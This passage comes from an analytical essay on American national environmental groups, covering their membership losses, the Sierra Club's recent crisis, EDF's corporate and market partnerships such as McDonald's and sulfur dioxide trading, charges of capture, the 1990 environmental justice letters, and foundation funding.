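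Olson's theory doesn't fully explain why people gave. In the mid-1980s, according to *Soviet-American Dialogue in the Social Sciences*, the dozen or so main national groups had more than a million dues-paying supporters, counting nobody twice, and almost 90 full-time lobbyists in Washington. Those supporters probably didn't all pay for the calendars. Many presumably gave because they were angry or thought it was right, and direct mail made giving easy. Such motives can overcome the free-rider problem, but only while the feeling lasts.

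### The losses after 1990

Many groups later lost members. Greenpeace USA lost about a third of its members between 1990 and 1993. Reports of the Wilderness Society's loss range from about 26 to 35 percent, and Baden and O'Brien put the Sierra Club's loss at 130,000 people. Mother Jones reported in 1995 that Greenpeace had cut its staff by 40 percent since 1991 and that the Sierra Club was cutting 40 employees to cover a $3.7 million shortfall.

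The losses began in 1990, three years before Bill Clinton became president, so he can at most have prolonged them. The popular explanation was nonetheless that donors had relaxed once he and Al Gore took office. The Los Angeles Times observed that the movement had been at its biggest and best funded in the 1980s, when it was fighting two Republican administrations. The recession that began in 1990 fits the dates better. Turnover among donors recruited by direct mail may also have contributed. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989 and the twentieth Earth Day in 1990 probably brought in many first-time donors, many of whom would have lapsed within a year or two whoever was president.

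Some of the other explanations for the fall are weaker. The *Los Angeles Times* pointed to polls in which fewer than 5 percent of Americans named the environment as a pressing national problem. Bosso and Guber report 2 percent for 2004, but add that most surveys over the previous thirty years had found much the same, so such steady low concern can't explain a sudden fall. *High Country News* repeats a suggestion from *The Economist* that local groups were drawing people away. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have traced where the lapsed donors went.

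Not every group shrank. NRDC grew from 138,000 members in 1990 to 170,000 in 1993. EDF, which was promoting market-based solutions, grew from 100,000 in 1990 to about 250,000 in 1994. Its budget rose only a little over 20 percent in the same period, so the new members probably brought in little money after recruitment costs. Waste360's *Environmental Groups Suffer Fate Of Big Business* describes a study of five groups in which only the Nature Conservancy had lost neither members nor revenue. The researchers credited its practice of buying land and avoiding lobbying and lawsuits.

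As they lost small donors, groups such as NRDC and Audubon relied more on foundations, wealthy donors and celebrity concerts. This kept the staff employed, but it made their budgets depend even less on ordinary members.

### Who kept chapters and elections

Bosso and Guber describe the Sierra Club, Audubon and the National Wildlife Federation as having remained chapter-based, although the Federation's chapters are really independent state affiliates. The Izaak Walton League also kept its local chapters, which send delegates to a national convention. It had 52,000 members in 1966 and 50,000 in 1991, so membership did not surge and then fall at the group that stayed closest to the old model. EDF and NRDC had no chapters.

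The Sierra Club still has an elected national board and elected local committees. Knox TN Today's *Sierra Club + Tiger (red-tailed hawk) + OR nature trail* (2026) describes one local group, the Harvey Broome Group in Knoxville, Tennessee. Its members elect a twelve-person executive committee, which chooses the officers and sends a delegate to the state chapter. In January 2026 the committee met at the home of one of the group's founders, appointed people to two empty seats, and appealed for "new blood". The members do govern the group, though evidently few want to serve on the committee. Some local groups are much more active than others.

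Donors who never meet have little say in a group's decisions because they aren't organized the way a local chapter is. In 1994 an animal-rights group asked the Sierra Club to join a tourist boycott of Alaska over the trapping of wolves. Many of the Club's members were in favor, but the Anchorage chapter was against it because a boycott would hurt local guides who themselves opposed the killing. The Club sided with the chapter. People can disagree about whether this was democratic, since a small organized body prevailed over a larger unorganized one.

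But the chapters don't run the Club. The New Republic's *What the Hell Is Going On at the Sierra Club?* reported that it had about 800 staff and an estimated 4,000 volunteers in 2023. Testa (2023), who then chaired the Club's council of chapter delegates, wrote that some chapters had no state staff and relied on national staff and local volunteers. In other chapters, national and state staff worked on different priorities.

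### The Sierra Club's crisis

The Sierra Club has more internal democracy than most of its peers, and it recently had a public breakdown. In 2023 it laid off staff to close a projected $40 million shortfall, more than a quarter of what it had spent the year before ($151 million). In July 2025 the board put the executive director, Ben Jealous, on leave. According to Inside Climate News' *Layoffs, Votes of No Confidence and a Leader on Leave*, the union representing nearly half the staff had already voted no confidence in him. The board later fired him.

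That November, the *New York Times* published an investigation by Fahrenthold and Brown (2025), *The Sierra Club Embraced Social Justice. Then It Tore Itself Apart*. Legal Planet, an environmental-law blog, quotes its main statistics in *What the Hell Happened To The Sierra Club?* (2025). The number of dues-paying members had fallen 27 percent since the start of 2021. In August 2025 the Club had 1.5 million "champions", its term for a broader category of supporters, about 60 percent below the 2019 peak. Labor costs doubled between 2016 and 2024. The reporters argued that the Club had taken up racial justice, labor rights and other causes while donations were plentiful, and so lost its focus and then its strength.

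Blackford, who succeeded Jealous, called the article a hit piece. She wrote that the Club had changed how it counts members, which makes comparisons difficult, and that it raised $20 million more in 2024 than in 2017. She also denied that 108 employees had ever worked only on equity. That number came from a director's objection to the 2019 budget, and the article had said that most of the 108 positions were held by existing staff with refocused duties, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Her reply is weaker on membership, because it offers a total of 3.38 million that includes email lists and gives no count of people who pay dues.

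Legal Planet's explanation is that the staff of liberal organizations tend to be to the left of the founders and donors, and that like-minded colleagues push one another further left. That may be part of it, but the dates also fit a simpler explanation. The dues-paying membership began falling at the start of 2021, just as Trump left office, as one would expect if donors had joined to oppose him. But this explanation doesn't account for 2025, when Trump was back and the Club, as Blackford conceded to the *Times*, got no comparable surge. *The Sierra Club has a plan to fight Trump — and fix itself* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that small donations were drying up at many environmental organizations. Working out how much damage the Club did to itself would require comparing its losses with theirs, using a common definition of a member.

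Elections did not prevent any of this. Jim Dougherty, the director who objected to the 2019 budget, said no one else on the board agreed with him. Members who disliked the Club's direction could have organized a slate of candidates, but it is much easier to stop paying. By February 2026, Blackford was telling McDonnell that membership was rising again. She also called the chapters one of the Club's strongest legal assets, because they give it standing to sue almost anywhere in the country.

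### Did staffed groups replace civic membership?

In *Diminished Democracy* (2003), the Harvard scholar Theda Skocpol argued that American civic life had moved "from membership to management", a shift that included environmental groups. The old federations gave people somewhere to meet and connected them to Washington. The groups that arose in the 1970s and 1980s were run by central staff, had few or no chapters, and recruited supporters individually by mail. Skocpol thought this made politics less equal, because ordinary people lost a route into it. She later applied the argument to the failure of a 2009–10 bill in Congress that would have capped the country's carbon emissions.

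In *Bowling Alone* (2000), Robert Putnam documented a decline in many kinds of civic participation by individuals. He also described groups that use membership mainly to raise money, whose members support the same cause but may not know that the others exist. He called the national environmental groups a "defensive light air force, not a massed infantry for change". Bosso and Guber write that scholars might challenge his evidence but nobody disputes the larger point.

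He has some support from inside the movement. In 2003 Deb Callahan, president of the League of Conservation Voters, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that 11 million Americans belonged to at least one environmental organization, nearly as many as belonged to the unions of the AFL-CIO. But she said that in most states in the mid-1990s, environmentalists had voted no more often than anyone else.

The thesis combines two claims, that organizations without members pushed out organizations with them and that membership itself became hollow. Walker and colleagues tested the first. They built histories of 4,832 organizations from the public affairs section of the *Encyclopedia of Associations*, recording when each began and whether it had members. Groups with members made up between 59 and 69 percent of the total throughout. The share of groups without members was highest in 1968, before the supposed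 takeover. From 1965 to 1997, about a third of the groups founded in an average year had no members.

They then tested whether memberless groups displaced membership groups in the peace, women's and human rights fields. If so, people should have founded fewer membership groups in the year after one with many memberless groups. The analysis controlled for congressional hearings, news coverage, federal grants and personal income. In the peace and human rights fields, having more memberless groups went with the founding of more membership groups, the opposite of displacement. The women's field showed a slight sign of displacement, but only before 1978. In all three fields, having more membership groups also went with the founding of more memberless ones.

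Walker and colleagues attribute this to a division of labor in which, for example, a legal defense fund argues cases for a membership group and a training center helps neighborhoods organize. They also cite the People's Project, an organization without members that employs canvassers to recruit members and donors for groups such as the Sierra Club. This helps the Sierra Club, but it is less reassuring than Walker and colleagues make it sound, because a person who signs up with a paid canvasser on the doorstep may be just the kind of member Putnam had in mind.

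They also found that the share of membership groups with chapters rose from about 21 percent in 1974 to more than 40 percent in 1998. This fits poorly with Skocpol's account. But the directory does not show whether anyone went to the meetings, and membership groups founded in recent decades tend to set up fewer chapters than older ones did.

The study does not analyze environmental groups in detail because the directory lists many of them in other sections. Each statistical test of a field rests on only 33 yearly observations. The study also counts each organization equally, whatever its size, and the median budget was about $319,000 for groups without members and $100,000 for groups made up of individuals. Groups without members could therefore have held a steady share of the organizations and a much larger share of the money.

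Most importantly, the study did not measure how far membership had been reduced to giving money, as Walker and colleagues concede. They cite a 1985 survey by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Jack Walker, which asked people which groups they belonged to and which they had only given money to. People reported 928 memberships in answer to the usual question about belonging. Including the groups they had only given money to raised the number of ties to 2,033. By the middle of the direct-mail boom, then, more than half of Americans' ties to organizations could consist only of donations, though one survey can't show a trend.

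## What did working with companies and markets achieve?

When Fred Krupp became executive director of EDF in 1984, the group had no savings and was spending $3 million a year on an income of $2.25 million. Krupp recalls in strategy+business' *The Making of a Market-Minded Environmentalist* that he had expected to spend his career suing companies, and that most of the staff wanted EDF to be a group of first-class litigators like NRDC. A few people in the California office were instead working on a system that would let irrigation districts sell spare water to Los Angeles, so that nobody had to dam the state's last wild rivers. They had also argued before regulators that saving electricity was cheaper than generating it, and the utility Pacific Gas & Electric eventually dropped plans for ten power plants.

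In November 1986, Krupp made the case for this approach in the *Wall Street Journal*. He described a first stage of environmentalism that conserved wild land and a second that fought pollution with laws and lawsuits. In the third stage, environmentalists would help find cheaper solutions, working in "coalitions of former enemies" (quoted in HuffPost's *Thirty Years Of Third-Stage Environmentalism*). Krupp thought that a law that only sets limits gives companies no reason to do better, but that if cutting pollution paid, managers would look for ways to do it even if they disliked environmentalists.

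On the day the article appeared, C. Boyden Gray, counsel to Vice President George H.W. Bush, phoned him and invited him to the White House. Barry Commoner, a biologist on the left, called the approach "cynical and gutless".

### The McDonald's task force

In the 1970s, McDonald's switched from paperboard to plastic foam for its sandwich boxes, partly because people worried about the trees. A study it commissioned from the Stanford Research Institute had favored foam, which took less energy to make. By the late 1980s, the foam "clamshell" had become a symbol of waste. The Citizens' Clearinghouse for Hazardous Wastes, a network of local groups, ran a "McToxics" campaign against it, and cities including Berkeley, Portland and Newark banned foam food packaging. According to EBSCO's *McToxics Campaign Begins*, the company's general counsel, Shelby Yastrow, decided McDonald's would have to give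 way and began talking to Krupp when both were due to appear on the same television program.

EDF had its own reason to talk. Marcia Aronoff, an EDF manager, explained in Resources' *Environmental Advocacy Prospects for the Twenty-First Century* that policy in Washington was deadlocked and EDF saw little hope of stricter federal rules for paper-making. EDF went to a very large buyer of paper instead.

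McDonald's and EDF set up a task force in August 1990, with four members from McDonald's and three from EDF. McDonald's gave the group access to its restaurants, distribution centers and suppliers. EDF brought scientists who knew about waste, and a good reputation among environmentalists. One of the scientists, a molecular biologist, had to learn to make burgers.

The terms kept EDF and McDonald's independent of each other. The Los Angeles Times' *McDonald's to Do Away With Foam Packages* reported that EDF took no payment and that McDonald's could not use EDF's name for promotion. In return, McDonald's did not promise to follow EDF's advice, and neither side had to sign a joint report.

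Those terms mattered within three months. McDonald's was collecting used foam for recycling at about 1,000 restaurants and planned to extend the program nationwide. A teaching case from WDI Publishing says Krupp told the president of McDonald's USA that he would publicly refuse to endorse it. After several days of argument, the company gave up foam sandwich boxes. Yastrow said the deciding point was that a paper wrap would work as well in the kitchen and take up 90 percent less space. Recycling could not match that reduction because customers took 60 percent of the packages out of the restaurant. He added that EDF also knew how environmentalists would react. A paid consultant could have made the argument about bulk, but its threat to withhold approval would have meant little.

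People still disagreed about whether paper was better than foam. Defenders of foam cited a study by the firm Franklin Associates, but it had compared foam with paperboard boxes. Richard Denison, an EDF scientist on the task force, redid the calculation for the new wrap, which weighed a third as much as a box. The Christian Science Monitor's *Impact Studies Rouse Debate* reports that paper then did better than foam on energy, air, water and solid waste. Denison was not a neutral party, but a later Franklin study for McDonald's also favored the wraps, mainly because they were less bulky. GlobaLens' *McDonald's (B2)* (1995) reports that EDF told its members the change was both a "major victory" and an "interim step".

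The sandwich box was a small part of the company's waste, nearly 80 percent of which came from behind the counter. In April 1991, the task force produced a plan with 42 measures, such as smaller napkins, reusable meat crates and cardboard box recycling. The Roanoke Times' *McDonald's Out to Cut Garbage* (1991) reports that the plan aimed to eliminate at least 80 percent of the garbage from the company's American restaurants, which were sending 2 million pounds a day to landfills and incinerators. Two years later, the company's director of environmental affairs said in a court statement that the list had grown to 80 measures and that restaurants had adopted more than 40. The statement was later published by McSpotlight, a site run by critics of McDonald's.

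The partners announced their ten-year results together. According to the Environmental Defense Fund, McDonald's had eliminated 150,000 tons of packaging, recycled more than a million tons of cardboard and reduced restaurant waste by 30 percent. That is a real reduction, but it is well short of 80 percent and came mostly from recycling cardboard. At 2 million pounds a day, the restaurants would have thrown away about 3.65 million tons in ten years. The recycled cardboard equals 27 percent of that total, and the eliminated packaging about 4 percent. Anyone could see that the clamshell was gone, but the tonnages are the partners' own figures, and no outsider seems to have audited them.

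A member of the task force told Kellogg that the project had saved McDonald's about $1 million. Environmental Defense Fund's *McDonald’s saves billions cutting waste* estimates $6 million a year, so the "billions" in its title must be a mistake. Either way, EDF had asked for changes that cost the company little or nothing. The project also influenced Burger King's messaging. Burger King used the report's reasoning in the message on its bags, although it already wrapped its sandwiches in paper.

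EDF's members had little to do with the task force. *Ecologists Wooed McDonald’s Quietly*, a Los Angeles Times column, pointed out that neither they nor the public took part in the negotiations. EDF had mobilized hardly anyone, and it didn't need to, because local campaigners and city councils had already made the clamshell a liability for McDonald's. This suggests that a group can do without its own power to mobilize people if others have it.

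### How a permit market works

The other great success EDF claims is the program against acid rain. Sulfur dioxide from coal-burning power plants was turning to acid in the air and killing fish in northeastern lakes. Congress had argued about the problem for more than ten years without passing a law.

The solution was cap and trade. The government sets a limit on total emissions, issues permits that add up to the limit, and lets companies buy and sell them. Suppose two plants each emit 100 tons a year and the government wants to halve the total. It gives each plant 50 permits, each good for one ton. Plant A can cut up to 80 tons at $200 a ton. Plant B is older, and its cuts cost $600 a ton. If they trade, A cuts 80 tons and sells its 30 spare permits to B for $400 each.

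| | Each plant cuts 50 tons | The plants trade |
|---|---|---|
| A's emissions | 50 tons | 20 tons |
| B's emissions | 50 tons | 80 tons |
| Total emissions | 100 tons | 100 tons |
| A's cost | $10,000 | $16,000 − $12,000 = $4,000 |
| B's cost | $30,000 | $12,000 + $12,000 = $24,000 |
| Total cost | $40,000 | $28,000 |

Both plants save $6,000 and the air is just as clean overall. This works because of the cap. If a third plant opens, it has to buy permits from the other two, and the total stays at 100 tons. Without a cap, plants could trade credits while the total rose with each new plant.

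EDF had a large part in the design. It had worked with the Harvard economist Robert Stavins and a senator from each party on *Project 88*, a report for the winner of the 1988 presidential election, and one chapter proposed sulfur dioxide trading. After Bush won, Gray told Krupp that the president would consider a market-based plan if EDF wrote one. At one point the administration asked EDF to approve trading without a cap, but EDF refused and held out for a mandatory 50 percent cut. It also proposed letting plants bank unused permits for later years, which rewards early cuts. After the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 passed, EDF helped the administration write the regulations, as Graff recounts.

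Krupp says EDF lost some supporters and one of its biggest donors over this work. Other environmentalists objected that companies would now "pay to pollute", and he concedes that EDF explained the declining cap badly. Trading also suits some pollutants better than others. Krupp wants an outright ban on mercury, which collects near its source. If the trade in the table were for mercury, a neighborhood beside Plant B would suffer.

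The law capped power plants' emissions at about 9 million tons a year, roughly half the 1980 level, starting with the dirtiest plants in 1995. Richard Schmalensee and Stavins reported in 2013 that emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, even though coal-fired plants generated 25 percent more electricity. Instruments in the smokestacks measured the emissions, so the figures do not depend on the plants' owners reporting honestly.

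Graff puts the cost at about 10 percent of what opponents had predicted, but opponents had an incentive to overestimate it. In 2000, Curtis Carlson and three other economists estimated that trading could eventually save $700–800 million a year compared with a uniform emissions standard, but they found that most of these savings had not appeared in the first two years. Much of the fall in costs came from better technology and cheaper low-sulfur coal, which railroads were hauling from Wyoming at lower rates. The law's flexibility let plants take advantage of that coal, but a uniform standard would have done the same if it let plants choose how to meet it.

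An even less favorable 2018 study by Ron Chan and colleagues estimated that trading saved only about $200 million in 2002. It also found that, compared with a case in which each plant emitted only what its own permits allowed, trading had moved pollution toward more densely populated areas, where it did more than $2 billion of additional damage to health. The cap still did a great deal of good because total emissions fell so far. Most of the program's benefit seems to have come from the cap, and trading may have mattered mainly because it got the cap through Congress.

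That is still a large achievement for access. HuffPost's contributor argues that it did harm later, because politicians learned from it to expect environmental policies that benefit everyone, and to dismiss as old-fashioned any policy that plainly costs industry something. The contributor doesn't test this claim. The best example in the post is a voluntary plan to protect the dunes sagebrush lizard in the Texas oil fields. The plan's details were secret even from the federal government. A court let the plan replace protection under the Endangered Species Act, and the government eventually listed the lizard as endangered in 2024. But the plan lacked the legal limit and public measurement that EDF had insisted on in 1990.

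### Charges of capture

Mother Jones took pollution credits and the McDonald's agreement as signs that Washington environmentalists had become indistinguishable from other political players. Critics call this capture, meaning that a group comes to serve the interests it set out to change, though the charge fits other deals better.

In January 2008, the bleach maker Clorox introduced Green Works, a line of plant-based cleaners with the Sierra Club's logo on the label. The Club received a share of the sales, worth roughly half a million dollars in the first year. Many members and some chapters were furious and asked how the Club could now criticize Clorox's other products. Executive director Carl Pope replied that the Club had reviewed the products and that a familiar brand would bring green cleaners to ordinary shoppers. At first it did, and Green Works quickly became the leading brand of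 its kind, but sales fell sharply in the recession.

A larger arrangement stayed secret until February 2012, when *Time* magazine revealed that the Sierra Club had accepted more than $25 million from the natural gas industry between 2007 and 2010. Most of it came from people connected with the drilling company Chesapeake Energy, including its head, Aubrey McClendon. The money paid for the Club's campaign against coal, the main competitor of gas in power plants. Meanwhile, Pope publicly praised gas as a cleaner fuel while local members in Pennsylvania and New York fought gas drilling. Michael Brune, who replaced Pope in 2010, ended the donations and turned down about $30 million more. He argued that a group should not take money from an industry it needs to change. Pope said in his defense that he had favored gas over coal before the money came.

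Pope may well be right, since the Club had long opposed coal plants and McClendon would pay for a campaign that suited him. The Club campaigned openly against gas after Brune refused the money. The money may have held it back until then, but Brune was also more hostile to gas than Pope, and scientists were learning more about methane leaks. The episode therefore can't fully show whether the money influenced the Club or McClendon chose a group that already suited him. The secrecy is easier to judge, because members fighting a drilling company had no way of knowing that its chief executive was paying for their organization's work.

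The Nature Conservancy buys land, so it has always worked with landowners and companies. In a May 2003 *Washington Post* series, David Ottaway and Joe Stephens reported that executives of companies with poor environmental records sat on the Conservancy's boards, and that it had drilled for gas on a Texas preserve that was one of the last homes of the Attwater's prairie chicken. It had also sold land with building restrictions to trustees and supporters, who paid a reduced price and made up the difference with tax-deductible gifts. The Conservancy replied that the gas income paid for conservation and that the restrictions lowered the land's value, but within two months it banned land sales to insiders and new drilling on its preserves. A Senate committee also investigated. In 2014, the writer Naomi Klein reported that a new well had been drilled on the Texas preserve in 2007. The Conservancy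 answered that an older lease had required it to allow the drilling.

The 2007 buyout of the Texas utility TXU is the hardest of these cases to judge. EDF was fighting TXU's plan for eleven coal-burning units, both in public and before state regulators. Two private equity firms that wanted to buy TXU asked EDF, and then NRDC, what would win their approval. The buyers agreed to drop eight of the units and to support mandatory federal limits on greenhouse gases, which both groups had just begun to advocate through the US Climate Action Partnership, a coalition of companies and environmental groups. EDF and NRDC endorsed the sale. Texas activists complained that three units would go ahead and that two national groups had settled a fight that many others were also part of. EDF answered that securing eight cancellations was better than continuing a case it might lose.

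Neither group took a fee, and stopping eight large coal units was a far bigger concession than any McDonald's offered. But the buyers also had financial reasons to avoid building so many plants, so EDF can't take credit for all eight. EDF had leverage because it was already fighting the company.

| Case | Money from the company's side | Could the group walk away? | Who could check the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
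| McDonald's | None | Yes, and Krupp threatened to | Customers, for the foam; only the partners, for the tonnage |
| Sulfur dioxide | None known | Yes, and it refused trading without a cap | Regulators and outside economists |
| Clorox | A share of sales | Only by giving up the income | Mostly the Club itself |
| Gas donations | More than $25 million | Yes, but it cost about $30 million | Nobody, until *Time* reported it |
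| Nature Conservancy | Gifts and gas royalties | Not from existing leases | Reporters and a Senate committee |
| TXU | None known | Yes, until it endorsed the sale | Anyone, since plants are hard to hide |

Payment matters largely because a group that walks away from a partner loses the money. Outside checks matter even when no money changes hands, because a group that has announced a success has its own reputation to protect and may be slow to report that its partner fell short.

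### Walmart and the recent record

EDF's largest partnership is with Walmart, and in 2006 it opened an office near the company's headquarters in Arkansas. EDF takes no money from Walmart. But according to E&E Daily's *Market Approach to Fighting Pollution Produces Results* (2013), it received $13.2 million in 2012 from the Walton Family Foundation, the charity of Walmart's founding family, and a grandson of the founder sat on EDF's board. EDF replied that the foundation had no connection with Walmart's executives and that nearly all the money was for fisheries and fresh water. That is a fair answer to the charge that Walmart bought EDF's approval, but the family is also Walmart's largest shareholder, and a group might hesitate to offend the family.

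Stacy Mitchell of the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which opposes corporate concentration, told E&E Daily that EDF's involvement mostly helped Walmart's public relations. The article also credited the partnership with helping to cut greenhouse gas emissions from the company's operations by 20 percent. In 2017, Walmart, EDF and other groups launched Project Gigaton, which asked suppliers to avoid a billion tons of emissions by 2030. Walmart announced in early 2024 that suppliers had already met that goal. But suppliers report their own figures, which depend on estimates of what would otherwise have been emitted. In December 2024, Walmart said it would probably miss its 2025 and 2030 targets for its own operations, where emissions are easier to measure.

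No study seems to have compared companies that work with environmental groups with otherwise similar companies that don't, so it is hard to say how much of any improvement a partnership causes. There is better evidence on what happens to corporate promises in general. A 2025 study by Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu examined 1,041 companies whose emissions targets were due in 2020. About 60 percent reported meeting their targets, 9 percent missed them, and 31 percent had stopped mentioning them. The press had covered only three of the failures.

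## Whose priorities did the large groups follow?

Critics often charged that the national groups worked on whatever their funders cared about, and the Sierra Club's secret gas money was an extreme case. Critics also charged that the groups worked on whatever their own staff cared about, and that the staff were nearly all white and well educated and lived far from the worst pollution. In 1990, activists from poorer communities made both charges in two letters to the groups.

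### The letters of 1990

The Gulf Coast Tenant Organization, which began by organizing public-housing tenants in Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama, sent the first letter in January. One of its organizers recalls in Southern Exposure's *Tenants and Toxics* (1993) that tenants near New Orleans won repairs to their homes, then pointed out that the chemical plants next door were still poisoning them. The organizer says the letter went to the "Big Ten", but AlterNet's *Greens Get Real* (2000) names only eight recipients. According to Paul Ruffins, a Black environmentalist who wrote about the dispute the year the letter was sent, three Black civil rights leaders and several environmental activists signed it. The signers called racism and the whiteness of the movement "our Achilles heel".

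The second letter, dated March 16, came from the SouthWest Organizing Project (1990), a community group in Albuquerque. About a hundred people signed it, including pastors, professors, union organizers and the governor of Isleta Pueblo. They complained that the Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society had supported a national monument that included 13,000 acres of Acoma Pueblo's ancestral land, and that Audubon and others opposed the sheep grazing that a successful Chicano business project depended on. The signers also objected to the groups' corporate donors, including Exxon, Dow and Waste Management, and argued that groups accountable to such companies could not represent the people living with the pollution. They blamed "racist and exclusionary practices" for the lack of people of color among executives and board members.

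In both letters, activists told the groups to stop operating in communities of color within 60 days, and not to resume until leaders from those communities made up 35 to 40 percent of their staff. The activists also wanted lists of nonwhite employees with their salaries and job classifications.

The complaint about hiring was accurate. Ruffins cites an informal 1988 survey of eleven environmental nonprofits that found six minority board members in total and a professional staff that was 1.8 percent minority. The Los Angeles Times' *Race, Poverty Issues Grow Among Environmentalists* reports that five of the Wilderness Society's 130 professionals were minorities. The groups conceded that their record was poor but denied racist motives. Michael Fischer, the Sierra Club's executive director, said that minorities rarely applied. A more useful explanation came from Gerry Stover, a Black recruiter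 for the groups, who told the newspaper that they paid below-market salaries and expected applicants to have already volunteered in the movement. Those conditions favor people who can afford to work for little or nothing.

The problem predated professionalization, though. AlterNet reports that the Sierra Club excluded Black people, Jews and other minorities well into the 1960s, when volunteers still largely controlled it. Groups closer to the grassroots also had mostly white leaders. In May 1990 the new Southwest Network for Environmental & Economic Justice (1990) wrote to organizations it considered friendly, including Greenpeace and the Citizens' Clearinghouse for Hazardous Wastes. It thanked them for their help and urged them to make people of color half of their staff and board within a year.

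The complaint about priorities is harder to assess because it depends on whose priorities a group should follow. Ruffins pointed out that the large groups had spent far more effort on whales and dolphins than on air pollution in cities, where Black boys were dying of asthma at three times the rate of white children. But a club whose members joined to protect wild land may represent them faithfully by working on wild land. Fischer was already trying to persuade the Sierra Club's board to give grants to communities of color fighting toxic dumps before the March letter arrived. High Country News reports that one director, trembling with anger, told him he was turning a conservation group into "a social welfare organization". In this case Fischer, the head of the professional staff, was more willing to help than the board the members had elected.

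### What the groups did about it

The groups responded with meetings, recruitment and new programs. In April 1990, NRDC joined a lawsuit against a toxic-waste incinerator in Vernon, a minority neighborhood near Los Angeles. Fischer and NRDC's director, John Adams, attended a national summit of environmental leaders of color in October 1991, where a panel criticized them for three hours and then gave them three minutes to reply.

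About twenty years later, High Country News asked the groups what they had done. None claimed to have met the 60-day demand. The Sierra Club had hired its first environmental justice organizer in 1992 and by then had twelve, the largest such staff among the groups. The program's budget was about $1 million a year, only about 1 percent of the Club's revenue. NRDC had put environmental justice in its mission statement. The National Parks Conservation Association had started a cultural diversity program in 1996 and ended it in 2003. EDF's Fred Krupp called the letter "galvanizing" but thought the demand to stop operating ignored good working relationships EDF already had. The groups were describing their own work, and they listed programs more often than results.

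Grassroots activists remained dissatisfied. In November 1994, people from 400 local groups sent the fifteen largest organizations an open letter asking for a meeting. The senders say in Community Rights US (1994) that they got only a brief, polite reply from the Sierra Club. In a 2014 study, Dorceta Taylor found that people of color made up 12 to 15 percent of staff at environmental organizations, according to Chief Organizer's *Environmental Racism, Yes, Environmental Diversity, Still No, 25 Years Later* (2014). The 1988 survey covered a different set of organizations, so comparing the two figures gives only a rough measure of the change. The increase is probably real, but it falls far short of what the letters demanded.

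Working for a community also requires deciding who speaks for it. In 2009 the Hopi Tribal Council voted unanimously to declare the Sierra Club, NRDC and two other groups unwelcome on Hopi land, because they had helped close a power station that bought the tribe's coal. But many leaders of the campaign against coal were Hopi or Navajo.

### Does foundation money steer a movement?

Foundations gave the groups more of the money that could shape a program than did the corporate donors blamed in the letters. The best-known theory of how such money affects a movement is the channeling thesis, from Jenkins and Eckert's study of the civil rights movement, *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986). In their account, people first protest through their own churches, colleges and local organizations. Foundations then respond by funding organizations they regard as reliable, usually moderate ones with paid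 staff. Those organizations grow faster than the rest, and the movement shifts toward lawsuits, research and lobbying, even if no single group changes its own priorities.

Jenkins and Eckert tested this by comparing the timing of protests and foundation grants. Grants rose after the protests had grown, so foundations had not started the movement. Most of the money went to moderate groups, but it did not simply tame the movement. Professional groups helped secure and enforce the protesters' gains, and protest declined partly for other reasons.

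The Voter Education Project, which foundations began funding in 1962, shows how mixed the effects of this money could be. The Kennedy administration favored the project partly because it preferred voter registration to sit-ins and freedom rides. But the money also helped pay young organizers to work in some of the most dangerous counties in the South.

Jenkins and Abigail Halcli counted only three foundations that funded social movements in the early 1950s, according to *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement*. Greater Diversity News' *Funding a Social Movement* reports that the Ford Foundation supported dozens of civil rights groups between 1965 and 1970 but gave by far its largest grants to two of them.

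Megan Ming Francis offers a better example of a funder changing what an organization did. In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), she argues that the NAACP's biggest funder, the Garland Fund, caused it to shift from campaigning against lynching and other racial violence to working on education, which she calls movement capture. The NAACP existed before the grants, so the fund can't merely have picked a group that already had the agenda it wanted. But lynchings were also becoming rarer, and southern senators kept blocking anti-lynching bills, so the NAACP had its own reasons to change focus.

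Channeling fits the early environmental law groups less well, because Ford helped create NRDC instead of redirecting an existing protest group. It may fit the 1980s better, when thousands of local groups were fighting toxic waste with little foundation support. In 1990 the Los Angeles Times wrote that the large groups might lose grants to these smaller groups unless they hired more minorities. That would have been the opposite of channeling, because funders would have shifted their money to the protesters.

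### Where the grants went

*Cultivating the Grassroots*, a 2012 report by Sarah Hansen for the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy (NCRP), found that organizations with budgets above $5 million made up 2 percent of environmental charities and received half of all contributions and grants in 2009. NCRP wants foundations to give more to poor communities, and Hansen wrote the report to persuade them.

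The figure includes gifts from individuals, so it doesn't measure foundations' choices alone. Two percent of the about 28,700 environmental charities is more than 570 organizations, a much larger set than the Group of Ten. Groups of that size had received 40 to 50 percent of contributions since 1989, so the concentration wasn't new. *Support Grass-Roots Environmentalists*, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, cites the political scientist Christopher Bosso's finding that about 25 national organizations took 70 percent of the revenue. Hansen attributes only 50 to 60 percent of revenue to all groups above $5 million, so Bosso must have been counting a narrower set of organizations.

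Hansen's data on grants from large foundations are more relevant to the charge. From 2007 to 2009, 15 percent of their environmental grant money was for work that benefited marginalized communities, and 11 percent was for "social justice" strategies, her proxy for organizing and advocacy on behalf of the worst off. Grant money from foundations that specialized in the environment was only about a third as likely as other foundations' money to benefit marginalized groups. This suggests that the funders who knew the national organizations best were the least inclined to support work outside them.

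Another figure in her report seems to suggest the opposite. In a survey of 196 environmental foundations, 74 percent of climate money went to "advocacy, organizing and public policy-related strategies". But that category covers both neighborhood organizing and Washington lobbying, so the figure doesn't show how much the foundations spent on organizing.

More recent figures are not strictly comparable. NCRP's *Growing Resources for Climate Justice Grassroots* (2023) reports, citing the data service Candid, that only 3.75 percent of philanthropic funding for reducing climate change goes to efforts oriented toward justice and equity. That figure covers only climate work, apparently worldwide. Inside Philanthropy's *Climate Change and Clean Energy Philanthropy* (2022) found that large established groups and organizations that pass grants on to others still received the most American climate money,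 though funding for environmental justice was growing.

Large groups were often less dependent on any one foundation than small ones were, so concentration does not prove that funders controlled them. When several foundations cut their giving in the early 2000s, the Sierra Club replaced the money with smaller grants and gifts from wealthy donors. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the Safe Energy Communication Council, which had a staff of about seven, lost its main grants and closed in 2003. A group with half a million donors can more easily refuse a foundation's terms, even if those donors never meet.

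### The split over NAFTA

In 1993 the large groups had to decide publicly whether to accept an insider bargain. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) would remove most barriers to trade between the United States, Canada and Mexico. Many environmentalists feared it would lead factories to move to Mexico to escape pollution rules. The Clinton administration needed votes in Congress, so it negotiated a side agreement on the environment.

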